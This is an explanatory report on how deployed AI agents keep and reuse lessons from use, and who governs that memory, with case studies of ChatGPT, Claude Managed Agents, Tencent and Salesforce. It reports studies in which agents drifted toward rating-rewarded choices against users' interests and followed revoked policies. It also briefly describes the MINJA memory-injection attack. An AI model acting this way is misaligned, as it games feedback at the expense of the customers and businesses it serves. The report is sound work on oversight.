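# Who decides what a deployed AI system keeps and reuses from its use

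## What deployed AI systems keep from use, and where the decisions lie

A large language model is a program that produces text from patterns it learned in training. When such a model also carries out tasks with software tools, people call it an agent. In its basic form, a model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, but many products now write notes about their users, save lessons from finished tasks for later ones, or feed records of use back into training. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works on such systems, stresses how much influence this gives old information. A saved preference can determine how an agent uses a tool, and a months-old summary can override fresh evidence because the agent's search finds it more readily.

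A retained lesson is anything a system keeps from past use that can shape its later behaviour. Someone, or a rule someone set, determines which lessons the system keeps, whom they affect and when they are removed. Curation authority is the recognised right to make these decisions, which usually involve the provider, which makes the AI system, and the deployer, which puts it to use.

In a hypothetical case, a retailer's AI agent handles complaints and, after some weeks, writes a note that customers who mention a lawyer accept a partial refund. The note is accurate, and agents that follow it close cases faster and pay out less. Its accuracy and usefulness do not settle whether the retailer may keep it, because the law may have entitled some of those customers to a full refund, and the note records only that they accepted less.

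*Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments that produced something close to this. In one, a simulated service agent stored its past cases together with the customers' ratings. Its behaviour stayed stable until, between the 50th and 60th rounds, it granted an unreasonable refund and got a high rating. After that it linked refunds with high ratings, and its safety score fell sharply. In a second test, the researchers gave seven leading models of the time a hand-written history of past cases and then a new request, across 40 test cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. In more than 60% of test cases, models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro chose what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the business. Without the stored history they never did this. The researchers designed the histories to invite the mistake, so the figure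 measures how susceptible the models were, not how often such histories build up in real service.

The lessons a system retains from long use have passed through some selection process, but they may still be false, or true but unfair. "Wisdom" would be an obvious name for them, but the word needs quotation marks for this reason.

### Three places where a lesson can stay

The most familiar place for a deployed system to keep information from its use is a file of notes about one user. In *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, Frazier and Joseph (2025) describe these notes as separate inferences in ordinary language, which the agent reads as context for later requests. At the retailer, one shopper's file might include the line "threatened legal action in March, settled for half." Anyone who can open the file can read, correct or delete the line, but the shopper may not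 be able to open it. Frazier and Joseph point out that a colleague, a spouse or the platform might add entries without the user's knowledge, and that the agent might infer things about the user from conversations with other people. They also ask whether users can trust that a promise of deletion covers every backup and training set.

A memory store that many agents share has much the same physical form, a file or database that a model reads when it works, but it reaches more agents. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) describes such memory as explicit units that one can open and change individually. In *Learning to Remember*, Han, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare memory outside the model with memory inside it, and rate the outside kind strongest for permissions, deletion logs and provenance, which is the record of where a lesson came from, who approved it and what it replaced.

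Memory shared by several people raises problems that private memory does not. *GateMem* (2026), a benchmark for shared memory, tests whether an agent stays useful, keeps each person's material from people not entitled to it, and stops revealing what someone has asked it to forget. No method did well on all three at once. Giving the model the long history itself often produced the best balance, but required substantial computing.

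Weights are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. If the provider trains its next model on the retailer's transcripts, in which thousands of complaints mention a lawyer and end in a partial refund, the new model may offer half in such cases, even though the rule isn't written down anywhere. Lessons in the weights are harder to locate, as Han and colleagues note. Correcting them may take further editing or retraining, and they are the hardest kind to audit or delete. Engineers can still test the model by posing as a customer with a lawyer, but that covers only the cases they think to try.

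Reading the training data beforehand is not enough either. Shao and colleagues found that models trained on data they had generated themselves became less safe, even when the data contained nothing openly harmful. An extra round of safety training raised one such model's rate of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%.

A lesson stored in one place can also end up in another. If the provider has already trained the model on conversations in which agents followed the lawyer note, deleting the note from the store does not remove its effect on the weights.

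### Seven decisions

Seven decisions determine how a customer's complaint affects the agent's later behaviour: capture, selection, approval, scope, reuse, revision and deletion. Researchers have studied some of these more than others. Of the works that Ding and colleagues coded, 269 deal with retrieving stored material and 200 with writing it, while 87 deal with validating it and 66 with forgetting it.

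Capture determines what the system records. The retailer's agent logs the complaint, the word "lawyer", the sum paid and the closing of the case. It does not log what the customer could have claimed under the law, so no later step can take that into account. Most of the systems in the survey use a fixed extraction rule, so whoever wrote the rule chose what to record before any customer got in touch. Frazier and Joseph imagine an agent that lets users choose instead, asking after every prompt what to keep, for how long and for what purpose. But they expect the tedium to drive people to accept everything, as many do with website cookies.

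Selection determines which candidates from the captured material are kept, and the result depends mostly on the criterion. The lawyer note ranks near the top if the criterion is the average payout per closed case, but it may well be dropped if the criterion is the share of customers who received what the retailer owed them. Commonplace, an open-source project that builds knowledge bases for AI agents, compared more than 70 agent memory systems and concluded that the fundamental difference among them is who decides what to remember, ahead of the storage format. AI agents produced most of the reviews used in that comparison, so the conclusion is worth investigating but not established.

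Approval, or ratification, means that a named person or body explicitly accepts a lesson before it takes effect. Many systems have no such step. Ding and colleagues call validation "the missing gate", because an ordinary database makes a record live as soon as the software writes it. At the retailer, a staff lawyer who saw the note could ask how much the company owed these people, which the log doesn't show.

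A lesson also has a scope, the set of people or agents it can reach. "This customer settled for half" concerns one person, while "Customers who mention a lawyer accept half" concerns everyone who complains to the retailer. If the provider pools lessons from all its clients, the second note also concerns the other clients' customers. Scope can widen without anyone choosing it, such as when software merges several people's notes into one summary. Ding and colleagues therefore propose that no step in the life of a record may silently widen its scope. Cuadros, Maiga and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Collaborative Memory as Artificial Selection in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that agents repeat each other's errors when they share too little, but grow alike and make the same mistakes together when they share too much.

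Reuse concerns when a system retrieves a lesson and how much weight it gives that lesson. Ding and colleagues distinguish records that serve as evidence, preferences, policies, skills or commitments to act. The lawyer note began as an observation, which is a form of evidence, but an agent that retrieves it in the middle of a complaint may follow it as policy, even though nobody at the retailer adopted it as one. Instructions help somewhat. When Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as reference material and decide independently, the average rate of harmful choices in their tests fell from 71.8% to 51.4%.

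Suppose the retailer then revises its policy, adopting a new rule to pay whatever the law requires and marking the old note as revoked. The mark may have no effect. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, loaded five memory systems with a revoked policy and its replacement, on matters such as exporting personal data or approving a software release. They then asked each system an ordinary question and had nine models act on the results. None of the systems enforced revocation in every case. Two of them, one only with a non-default setting switched on, returned both policies and ranked the revoked one first. Agents using these two took the unsafe action in 43% of 1,620 trials. Prompting the models to disregard superseded facts reduced this only to 37%, since nothing in the retrieved text showed which fact was out of date. A filter that withheld revoked records from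 the models reduced it to zero. Whoever controls that filter therefore shares in the revision decision, even if they have no formal role in it.

Deleting a note takes more than removing its line, because summaries, search indexes and stored skills derived from it can remain. Some methods only lower a record's rank as it ages. Ding and colleagues do not count this as erasure, because the right query can still retrieve the record. They also see a conflict between deletion and provenance, because a permanent record of who approved what makes it harder to honour a request to forget. Deletion also doesn't reverse past effects. Removing the lawyer note does not pay anyone the missing half, and to do that the retailer would need to know which settlements the note influenced. Only 27 of the 435 works offer any mechanism for rollback, the reversal of what a bad record caused, and even fewer deal with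 effects outside the system, such as payments.

### Four selection regimes

A selection regime is the rule or process that determines which candidate lessons persist. Cuadros and colleagues distinguish four.

Under ungoverned persistence, whatever the agent writes stays, so the lawyer note would take effect at once, and so would a false note. Automatic selection keeps a lesson if it passes a test or improves a score. The lawyer note would pass easily because it saves money and closes cases.

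In what they call a constitutional or hybrid regime, people write the principles and software applies them. One of their examples is Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model criticises its own answers against a written list of principles. A principle against deceiving customers might not rule out the lawyer note, since an agent can offer half without saying anything false. Under human ratification, a person or a governing body decides whether each candidate becomes durable shared memory.

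| Regime | Selects for | Cannot select for | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ungoverned persistence | Ease of keeping | Quality, truth, provenance | Gradual drift; false memories persist |
| Automatic selection by metrics | Measurable performance | Judgement, coherence, honesty about what is known, diversity | The score rises while the thing it stood for does not; the system settles on a merely local best |
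| Human principles applied automatically | Compliance with principles at scale | Anything the principles omit | Gaps in the principles; high scores without the intended result |
| Human ratification | Sound judgement, institutional coherence, diversity of roles | Traits that depend on scale and that the person deciding cannot evaluate | Bottlenecks; the bias of whoever decides |

Cuadros and colleagues say they are not ranking the regimes. Metrics suit properties that a test can capture quickly, and ratification suits those with no clean measure. Human ratification would not necessarily stop the lawyer note either, because a manager with a refund budget to protect might welcome it. Their evidence comes from the records of one running system, with no comparison group, and they call for a controlled comparison of the regimes. Their conceptual point does not depend on that evidence. Even if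 a system's designers never considered who selects, its default settings act as a selection regime.

### The right to decide, and the duty to answer

The ability to write to a memory store is separate from the right to do so. An engineer with the password can write to it, and so can the agent. Customers may be able to as well. Shen and colleagues cite an attack called MINJA, in which a person with no access to the store, and no right to change it, talks to the agent in a way that leads it to write harmful records. Conversely, a shopper can have a good claim to see a note corrected but no means of correcting it. Access controls regulate who can write to the store, but they do not establish who should be able to, and providers, deployers, users and regulators can all make a case for themselves.

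Whoever decides may also have to answer for the decision. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, a study of European government, the political scientist Bovens (2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These need only be possible, and can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation. By this definition, publishing its memory store would not make the retailer accountable, because nobody in particular would be obliged to examine it. Nor would consulting customers beforehand, because accountability requires an actor to explain its conduct after it has acted.

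*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) applies the definition to AI. The forum questions a party responsible for the system, and "if there is no sanction, then there is no accountability." This matters most where selection is automatic. "The metric chose it" does not answer a question about the lawyer note, because a metric cannot justify itself or bear a penalty. Someone at the retailer or the provider chose the metric, and that person should answer. If they have a provenance record, they can show when the note arose and who allowed it, but if the lesson is in the weights, they can describe little more than the training data and the tests.

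A decision has legitimacy when it counts as rightly made, which is different from being correct or useful. In *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, Schmidt (2019) sets out three sources of legitimacy. The first two come from Fritz Scharpf's work: input legitimacy, which rests on people's participation and government's responsiveness to them, and output legitimacy, which rests on results that serve the common good. Schmidt added throughput legitimacy, which rests on the quality of the process in between, including its efficacy, accountability, transparency, inclusiveness and openness to consultation. Good results may make up for weak participation, and strong participation may make up for poor results. A good process makes up for neither, but a corrupt or biased one can discredit both the participation and the results.

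Schmidt writes about the European Union, which holds public power. The scheme fits a retailer only loosely, because a retailer has no public power and its customers can shop elsewhere, but it is still useful for assessing the lawyer note. Although the note saves the retailer money, output legitimacy depends on results for everyone the decision governs, including the customers who accepted half. Those customers had no part in the decision. If a manager had reviewed the note, signed it and filed the evidence, the retailer would have a better process and could answer questions about it, but those customers would still have had no say and would still not have received the other half.

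## ChatGPT's memory: the company's model chooses what to keep about a user

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, keeps notes about users who have its memory feature on. Each note affects only one user, so a bad one does less damage than the retailer's lawyer note, which affects everyone who complains. But the notes can cover a person's health, home, plans and fears, and OpenAI's software now writes and rewrites them without being asked.

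### From a list of notes to a background process

OpenAI's June 4, 2026 announcement, *Dreaming*, describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory. The first, saved memories, came out in April 2024. ChatGPT wrote short, separate entries during a conversation, relying on strong cues such as a user typing "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July." Users could open and search the list of entries. Entries tended to go stale. For example, the note about Singapore would stay the same after the trip ended.

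In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process it calls dreaming, which selects what to remember from the user's past chats. It picks up things people mention in passing as well as things they ask ChatGPT to remember. OpenAI ran it alongside the older list of saved memories because, by the company's account, dreaming was not good enough to work alone. The June 2026 version, Dreaming V3, works without the list. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that the old list held one fact per line, whereas the new system writes a prose profile under headings such as work, hobbies and travel.

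Free accounts did not have dreaming until then, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's memory is getting better, especially if you're on the free tier*. OpenAI says it could extend the process to them because it had cut the computing required about fivefold. The reduction also let it raise the memory capacity of paying subscribers, so how much the system can retain about a person depends partly on what that person pays.

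OpenAI has disclosed more about what the process does than about how it chooses what to keep. Its help page, *Memory in ChatGPT*, lists past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail as possible sources. Neither document explains what instructions the process follows, how often it runs, how it resolves conflicts between old and new remarks, or what it discards. New memories take effect without the user's approval, though the user may come across them later.

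The software also revises memories automatically. In OpenAI's example, it changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over. This stops ChatGPT from recommending restaurants in the wrong country. But the date alone doesn't show whether the user went. If the user cancelled the trip and never mentioned it, the revised note would be false, and it would seem more certain than the original.

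### How OpenAI measures good memory

OpenAI sets three criteria. Memory should carry useful context into later chats, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current as time passes.

OpenAI tests the first criterion with prompts that call for a fact about the user. In the published example, a user asks what to buy so that an underwater flash sets its exposure automatically. Without memory, ChatGPT gives a general shopping list and leaves the user to check what fits. With memory, it names a part that suits the user's camera, housing and flash. To test the second criterion, OpenAI can have a vegetarian user ask for meal ideas and check whether the suggestions contain meat. It tests the third with prompts whose right answer changes over time, such as a request for a takeaway dinner from someone who has since flown home.

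According to The Decoder, saved memories scored 41.5% on factual recall in 2024, the combined system scored 67.9% in 2025, and Dreaming V3, the newest system, scored 82.8%. The score for following preferences rose from 31.4% to 71.3%, and *ChatGPT Memory Gets a Major Upgrade* (Rocky, 2026) dates the lower score to 2024. The score for staying current rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1%. Dreaming V3 still fails about one in six recall prompts and one in four prompts that depend on time.

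OpenAI wrote the three criteria, built the tests and ran them on its own product. The criteria measure how well ChatGPT's answers fit the user. They don't measure whether the user wanted a fact kept, whether the profile contains a false inference that no test prompt covered, or whether a deleted fact is really gone. A system that kept everything could score very well on the first criterion. The second comes closest to covering the user's wishes, since OpenAI counts "don't bring up Stan again" as a preference, but the software has to retain something about Stan to follow that instruction.

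### What ChatGPT had stored about 65 people

Researchers outside OpenAI examined 2,050 memory entries from real ChatGPT accounts for *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 80 users through Prolific, a website that finds research participants. Each user had held at least 100 conversations and been active for at least 90 days. Nearly two thirds were from Europe and about a third from the United States. The participants used their right of access under the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, to get a copy of their data from OpenAI, then donated it to the researchers.

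The researchers searched these records for "bio", the tool ChatGPT uses to write, update and delete memory entries, and traced each entry to the user's message just before it. They found entries for 65 of the 80 people. The conversations contained 22,971 prompts, and roughly one in eleven led to an entry.

To find out who initiated each entry, they searched the user's message for terms such as "remember", "note that", "save" and "forget". Only 84 messages, or 4%, contained such a request, and the researchers conclude that ChatGPT created the other 96% unilaterally. Keyword matching would miss a request like "keep in mind that I'm allergic to nuts", and the terms they list are all English, although some participants wrote mainly in other languages. Still, the search would have to have missed more than 900 requests for users to have initiated even half of the entries.

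ChatGPT was already choosing most of the notes it kept about users before OpenAI introduced dreaming. According to OpenAI's documentation, as quoted by Dash and colleagues, ChatGPT could save useful details "without you needing to ask", and nearly all the entries in their sample arose that way. The bio tool writes entries one at a time during a chat, so these were saved memories, not the output of dreaming. The Decoder, however, says the 2024 feature saved only what users explicitly told it to, and OpenAI's announcement leaves much the same impression. Dreaming extended the software's role by drawing on many conversations at once and revising earlier notes.

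OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT should not proactively remember sensitive information. To check this, the researchers had GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's own models, label the entries using the GDPR's definitions. It found personal data in 28% of entries, but this is weak evidence about the policy because even a first name is personal data under the GDPR. Better evidence comes from the 151 entries (7%) with data in the special categories that the GDPR protects more strictly, such as health, sexual orientation and political opinion. More than half of the 65 people had at least one of these entries, most of which concerned health. Even if all 84 explicit requests had concerned such data, ChatGPT would have saved 67 of these entries without being asked. The labels are rough, however. Two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand and agreed with each other 88% of the time, but with the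 model only 73% of the time.

The legal categories also leave out much that people might consider private. About half of the entries (52%) recorded something about the user's state of mind, most often a desire. One noted a fear of failure, particularly over major career decisions. The model's labels for state of mind matched the researchers' own 93% of the time.

The researchers measured fidelity by how many of a memory's words also occurred in the text they compared it with, and the average was about 84%. The paper's summary presents this average as the share of memories that are "directly grounded in user context". The comparison text included memories from the user's earlier conversations, so a memory that repeated an old mistake would also have matched. When the researchers compared memories with the user's own messages in the same conversation, the average was 63%.

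A second test comes closer to measuring accuracy. GPT-4o, again given the earlier memories, judged whether each entry followed from what the user had said. It rated 77% as stated or fairly paraphrased, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the low ratings were unfair because GPT-4o was not given files that users had uploaded. Others were for entries that did go beyond what users had said. For example, one person asked for "bands like Nirvana", and ChatGPT recorded that the user likes Nirvana. That inference is harmless, but recording that a user has an illness because they asked about a symptom could do harm.

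### What users can see, correct and delete

Users of the June 2026 system can edit their memory summary by typing a correction or by highlighting a passage and changing it. They can also switch memory off, and some can return to the older list of saved memories. OpenAI explains what each control does, and most of them leave some stored information in place.

| What the user does | Effect | What remains |
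|---|---|---|
| Selects "Don't mention this again" | ChatGPT refers to the matter less | The chat, file or email it came from |
| Deletes a saved memory | ChatGPT stops using it in future | Mentions in past chats; OpenAI may keep logs of it for up to 30 days |
| Deletes a chat | The chat leaves the user's history | Any separate saved memory that ChatGPT made from it |
| Turns off "Reference chat history" | OpenAI schedules what it remembered from past chats for deletion within 30 days | The chats and the saved memories |
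| Selects "Delete and turn off memory" | The information shown in the summary goes, and memory stops | Past chats |

Someone who wants to remove a single fact, such as a past illness, may have to look for it in the summary, the saved memories, current and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Turning memory off is simpler, but the chats stay, and ChatGPT may build new memories from them if the user turns memory on again.

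Users can only correct what they can see, and the new system shows them less than the old list did. OpenAI calls the summary a high-level view, and it may omit details that are less relevant, "unsuitable for the summary", or from sources ChatGPT does not display individually. A separate feature, Sources, lists chats, files and emails that contributed to an answer, but it may not show every factor either. Users can also ask ChatGPT what it remembers about them, but the reply is generated text, and they have no complete record to check it against.

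Opinions differ on whether this is a loss. Rocky, a technology writer and heavy user of ChatGPT, finds the summary clearer than managing saved memories one by one. Glasp's *Your AI Is Dreaming About You* argues that recall improved while the record became harder to inspect. Glasp sells a note-keeping tool, so it has an interest in making this argument, but OpenAI's description of the summary supports it.

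A provider may also have its own reasons to hide a user's profile. Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's Bing search engine when it added a chatbot, recalled on social media in April 2025 that his team had first planned to let users see and edit their profiles. The team hid them after finding that people were very sensitive about what they said. For example, someone whose profile mentioned narcissistic tendencies would deny having any. This is one executive's recollection, and nothing shows that OpenAI leaves things out of its summary for the same reason. But it shows how a provider can come to treat an objection as a reason to hide a profile rather than check its accuracy. Users who denied being narcissistic may have been right, but they could no longer dispute the description once it was hidden.

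The user does not control every memory setting either. Parents can manage some settings on a teenager's linked account, and administrators can do so for a workplace. In OpenAI's products for healthcare and other regulated work, the improved memory is off until an administrator allows it. OpenAI's health-privacy agreement with those customers does not cover the feature, so staff should not enter patients' health information when using it. Even when a user has turned memory off, OpenAI may make limited use of context for safety in rare, high-risk situations. On personal accounts, OpenAI may also use chats and remembered information to train future models unless the user has turned that off too.

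The most dependable control comes before anything is stored. Temporary chats neither create nor update memories, although the user must choose "Unpersonalized" at the start to keep existing memories out of the conversation. Dash and colleagues also propose a tool that warns users when a prompt might lead to a sensitive memory and suggests a different wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" In a small trial with about 36 prompts, GPT-4o rated nearly all the new versions less revealing, and the researchers found the answers stayed useful in around nine cases out of ten. But users still have to watch their phrasing because they cannot control what the software does with it.

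### Whether software should do the choosing

The best argument for automatic curation is that people do not keep their own notes up to date. Frazier and Joseph expected users to tire of deciding what an agent may keep, and a list that only its owner can correct will still place the owner in Singapore after they have left. OpenAI designed dreaming for hundreds of millions of people and years of conversation. Its scores for staying current suggest that regular rewriting helps, although OpenAI chose the test. Many users would probably accept an occasional wrong guess about their taste in music if they didn't have to explain their camera again.

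Keeping memories up to date can be less work than it seems, though. The people in the study who had memories averaged about 32 entries each, which takes a few minutes to read. A profile drawn from years of chats, files and email is harder to review, but that is because OpenAI decided to collect so widely.

The objection to automatic curation is more about consent than effort. A person who mentions an illness to get an answer about diet has not asked for a lasting note about it, or agreed that the note may influence later answers about travel or work. Errors are also harder to catch when the software keeps rewriting its own text. Dash and colleagues saw signs, even in the older system, that earlier memories influence later ones. A user could find and delete a false line in a list, but when the software rewrites a profile in the background, the same mistake may return in other words, particularly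 if the chat it came from still exists.

Software could go on updating locations and camera models by itself, but ask the user to approve anything about health, sex life or political opinion before it takes effect. This would probably not be tedious, since the 151 entries with special-category data in the study belonged to 35 people, a little over four each. GPT-4o's modest agreement with the human labellers suggests that the software would sometimes fail to recognise such data. But the user would then be no worse off than now, when ChatGPT does not ask at all.

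OpenAI currently has most of the control over what ChatGPT remembers. The company decides what counts as useful, which tests the memory system has to pass and how much of the result to show users. Users can object to particular notes or refuse the feature altogether, but they have no say in the criteria, and OpenAI does not have to justify those criteria to any outside body. Users who leave face the problem of taking their notes to another provider.

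### When a court overrode deletion

For several months in 2025, neither users nor OpenAI could choose to erase a ChatGPT chat permanently. The New York Times had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement, and chats in which ChatGPT reproduced the newspaper's articles could serve as evidence. In May 2025, a federal judge therefore ordered OpenAI to keep all ChatGPT logs, including those of deleted chats, according to razomua.media's *ChatGPT Now "Dreams" in the Background*. The order applied to free and paid personal accounts, but not to the Enterprise and Edu versions sold to organisations.

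The court's order covered chat logs, not the profile that ChatGPT builds from them. But OpenAI tells users who want to remove a remembered fact to delete the chat it came from, among other steps. While the order stood, deleting a chat hid it from the user but did not erase it from OpenAI's systems. The court had weighed the newspaper's need for evidence against the burden on OpenAI. The users who wrote the chats were not parties to the case and had no direct part in the decision.

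OpenAI's duty to preserve newly deleted data ended in late September 2025, and razomua.media reports that the company then returned to its usual deletion practices. The dispute over the logs continued, and in November 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million chats with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected that this would harm its users' privacy, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in January 2026.

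## Team memory for AI agents: the customer organisation chooses

Companies that build agents on a provider's model usually have more say over memory than a ChatGPT user does. The provider supplies the storage and the software that tidies it, but the customer organisation decides which agents share a store, which of them can write to it and whether anyone checks the entries.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells a service of this kind called Claude Managed Agents. Developers at the customer organisation use it to run agents in sessions, and each session has its own transcript. The retailer from the earlier example could run its complaints agent this way, with one session per complaint.

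### Memory stores

A session starts with nothing from earlier sessions unless a developer attaches a memory store. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* describes a store as a collection of text documents, which the agent accesses as a folder using ordinary file tools. A developer can attach up to eight stores to a session, and each can hold 10,000 memories.

Each attached store is writable by default but can be made read-only. The file system blocks writes to a read-only store, so the restriction does not depend on the agent following an instruction. The retailer could keep its refund policy in a read-only store for all complaints agents and give each shopper a separate writable one. An agent could then record that a shopper prefers email, but could not change the policy. If the developer left the shared store writable, an agent could write the lawyer note there after one complaint, and agents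 handling later complaints could read it.

Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* gives examples from companies that use the feature. Rakuten, a Japanese online retailer, reports 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% less delay. The announcement does not describe the tasks or how Rakuten made the comparison, so the figures are weak evidence of what another company could expect. At Netflix, agents carry forward corrections that people make mid-conversation, so staff do not have to rewrite the agents' instructions by hand. An employee's passing remark can therefore also shape later work.

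### The change log and rollback

Every change to a memory adds a version to the store's history, and nobody can alter that version except to redact it. Anthropic's *Memory Versions* lists what can be recorded as the author of a change: a human user, an API key (a credential that lets a program use the service), a service account (an identity for a program) or an agent's session. If an agent wrote the lawyer note, the history would identify the session but not the person or program that started it. An investigator could look up the session and, if the retailer had kept the transcript, read the complaint that led to the note.

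The log categorises changes as created, modified or deleted, and has no category for approval. A note that a manager read and accepted therefore looks the same as one nobody opened, and a retailer that wants proof of approval has to record it separately.

To undo a change, a developer retrieves an earlier version and writes its text back as a new version, so the history contains both the mistake and the correction. But Anthropic may delete old versions after 30 days, except for recent versions of memories still in use. A dispute over a refund could easily start later than that, so the retailer would need to have exported the history before it was deleted.

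Redaction removes the text of an old version but keeps the record of who changed it and when. Anthropic suggests it for leaked passwords and for users' deletion requests. Redaction partly resolves the conflict between deletion and provenance that Ding and colleagues described. However, an auditor who finds a redacted entry cannot judge whether the lesson it held was fair.

These tools make it easier to explain a decision, but they do not provide the forum that Bovens's definition of accountability requires. The log belongs to the retailer's workspace, so a shopper who accepted half a refund cannot see it and may never learn that a note existed.

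### What happens in a dream

Agents write their notes one session at a time, so duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries build up. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) introduced a way to clean them up, which the company calls dreaming, the same name OpenAI uses for ChatGPT's background process. It is still a research preview. Anthropic's *Dreams*, the guide for developers, sets out the steps:

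1. A developer selects one memory store and between 1 and 100 past sessions, and chooses which Claude model will do the work. The developer can add instructions, such as "Focus on coding-style preferences; ignore one-off debugging notes."
2. The service copies the store. Claude works on the copy, so the original stays as it was.
3. Claude reads the notes and the transcripts. It merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds patterns it finds across the sessions. This usually takes from a few minutes to a few hours, and the developer can watch what Claude reads and writes.
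4. The job produces a second, reorganised memory store. If it fails or the developer cancels it, the partial result remains available for inspection.
5. The developer attaches the new store to future sessions, in place of the old one or alongside it, or else discards it.

The developer has most influence at the start, when it chooses the material Claude learns from. Claude would learn different lessons from a hundred complaints that closed quickly than from a hundred that ended in an appeal. The developer's instructions also affect what Claude reads closely, merges and drops. However, an instruction to change a particular sentence generally has no effect, so the developer has to make such edits by hand.

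Claude makes the detailed choices, including which remarks amount to a pattern. It prefers the latest value, which works well for a shopper's address but less well if an agent misreads the refund policy in November and contradicts a correct note from March.

A dream could easily produce a lesson like the lawyer note. Anthropic says dreaming finds patterns that a single agent cannot see, including "workflows that agents converge on", and offering half to anyone who mentions a lawyer would be such a workflow. Someone who checked the new memory store only against the transcripts would find the note accurate but would not learn what shoppers were legally entitled to.

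Anthropic lets customers choose between reviewing dreaming's changes first and having it update memory automatically. The separate output store makes review practical, since a developer can compare it with the original and discard it, paying only for the job. But reading a reorganised store with thousands of entries is slow, and people will be tempted to skip the review once a few dreams have turned out well.

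Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, found that its agents completed about six times as many test tasks with dreaming as without it. The lessons included workarounds for problems with file types and particular tools. Lessons like these are relatively safe to adopt automatically because they can be tested, for example by seeing whether a file opens, while a lesson about what shoppers will accept has no equivalent check.

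Going back to the original store after a dream can also be hard, even though the dream leaves that store unchanged. Anthropic's memory guide advises developers to switch to the new store and then archive or delete the old one. Deletion removes the old store's history too, and an archived store can't be unarchived or attached to new sessions. Keeping both stores attached is also risky, because agents in tests by Shen and colleagues often followed a revoked policy when they received it together with its replacement. It is probably safest to detach the old store but not archive or delete it until the new one has been in use for a while.

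### Tencent's Team Memory

The Chinese technology company Tencent released a beta version of Team Memory, an open-source system, in August 2026. It stores facts and preferences from chats, procedures from completed work (which it calls skills), wiki pages made from documents, and maps of a team's code. *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team* (Kerner, 2026) describes four levels of visibility: private items can be read only by their owner, team items by everyone on the team, restricted items by particular users, roles or agents, and agent items by one specific agent.

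New items start as private, so an agent's note reaches colleagues only if someone shares it. This is a safer default than a shared store that every agent can write to. Skills also go through a review before they are shared. Tencent Cloud's *TencentDB Agent Memory Tops 20,000 GitHub Stars in 90 Days* (2026) gives the example of one developer's troubleshooting method, which the team can review and pass on to other people and agents. The announcement does not specify who must review a skill or what standard it must meet.

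Correction is less developed than sharing. Kerner found nothing in Tencent's documentation about how to correct or retire a fact that other agents have already reused, or how to settle a conflict between two agents' memories. Suppose a developer shares a note that a payment service allows 30 seconds for a reply, and colleagues' agents write code that relies on it. If the true limit is 10 seconds, correcting the note does not fix the code. Tencent Cloud says each item has a usage history, which might help the team find the agents that used the note, but the team would still have to find and fix the affected code itself.

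Developers raised the same problems on social media within hours of the launch. One asked whose memory takes precedence when two teammates' agents record contradictory facts about the same piece of software. Another pointed to an earlier decision, writing that "someone has to decide what never gets written down". They were reacting to an announcement, not reporting failures in use, and Tencent may have added a correction process since.

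Teams still have good reason to want shared memory, because it can reduce errors caused by missing or inconsistent context. In a June 2026 VentureBeat survey cited by Kerner, 57% of enterprises had traced a confidently wrong answer from an agent to this problem. But any false entry in shared memory reaches the whole team.

### Salesforce's collective memory

Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, announced Agent Memory on December 3, 2026. According to Dotson's *Salesforce gives AI agents identities of their own and a collective memory* (2026), Agent Memory captures new information from agents' dealings with employees and customers. If a customer tells a sales agent that their company plans to expand into Europe, a marketing agent could later use that fact. FinWave Japan's *Salesforce、AIエージェントに固有IDと共有メモリを与える2機能の一般提供を開始* (2026) reports that more than 100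 companies already use the new features and task success rose by 32% in Salesforce's own benchmark.

A companion feature, Agent Identity, lets administrators set what each agent may read and do. An agent acting for an employee cannot exceed that employee's permissions. Salesforce's marketing chief, Desiree Motamedi, gave the example of an agent that can draft an email but cannot send it until she reviews it.

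Salesforce describes no such review for memories. Agent Memory runs on Data 360, the company's data platform, which extracts memories from conversations at intervals and makes them available within seconds, according to Salesforce's *Agentic Memory*. *How Agentic Memory Enables Durable, Reliable AI Agents*, by Bhonsle, Abraham and Govindarajan, explains that software decides whether to add, update, delete or ignore each candidate memory. The software gives trusted company records priority over casual remarks. It also gives each preference a confidence score from 0 to 1, capped at 0.75 if the preference is only inferred, and lets preferences fade unless something reinforces them. Facts about a person, such as their job or relationships, stay indefinitely.

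The organisation that buys the product configures the extraction and the access rules, and it can delete entries. The documentation describes no step in which someone approves an entry before agents use it, and no way for the person concerned to correct it. Access rules can stop a marketing agent from reading a customer's remark about the European expansion, but they can't establish whether the customer meant it to go further than the sales conversation.

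Other products show that approval is technically possible. Odin AI's *Memory Settings* describes a queue where a person sees each proposed memory, the message that prompted it and a confidence score, then approves or rejects the memory. ByteChef, a platform for building automated workflows, lets users edit their own memories, but only administrators can edit a live agent's memories, because these change how the agent behaves on its next run.

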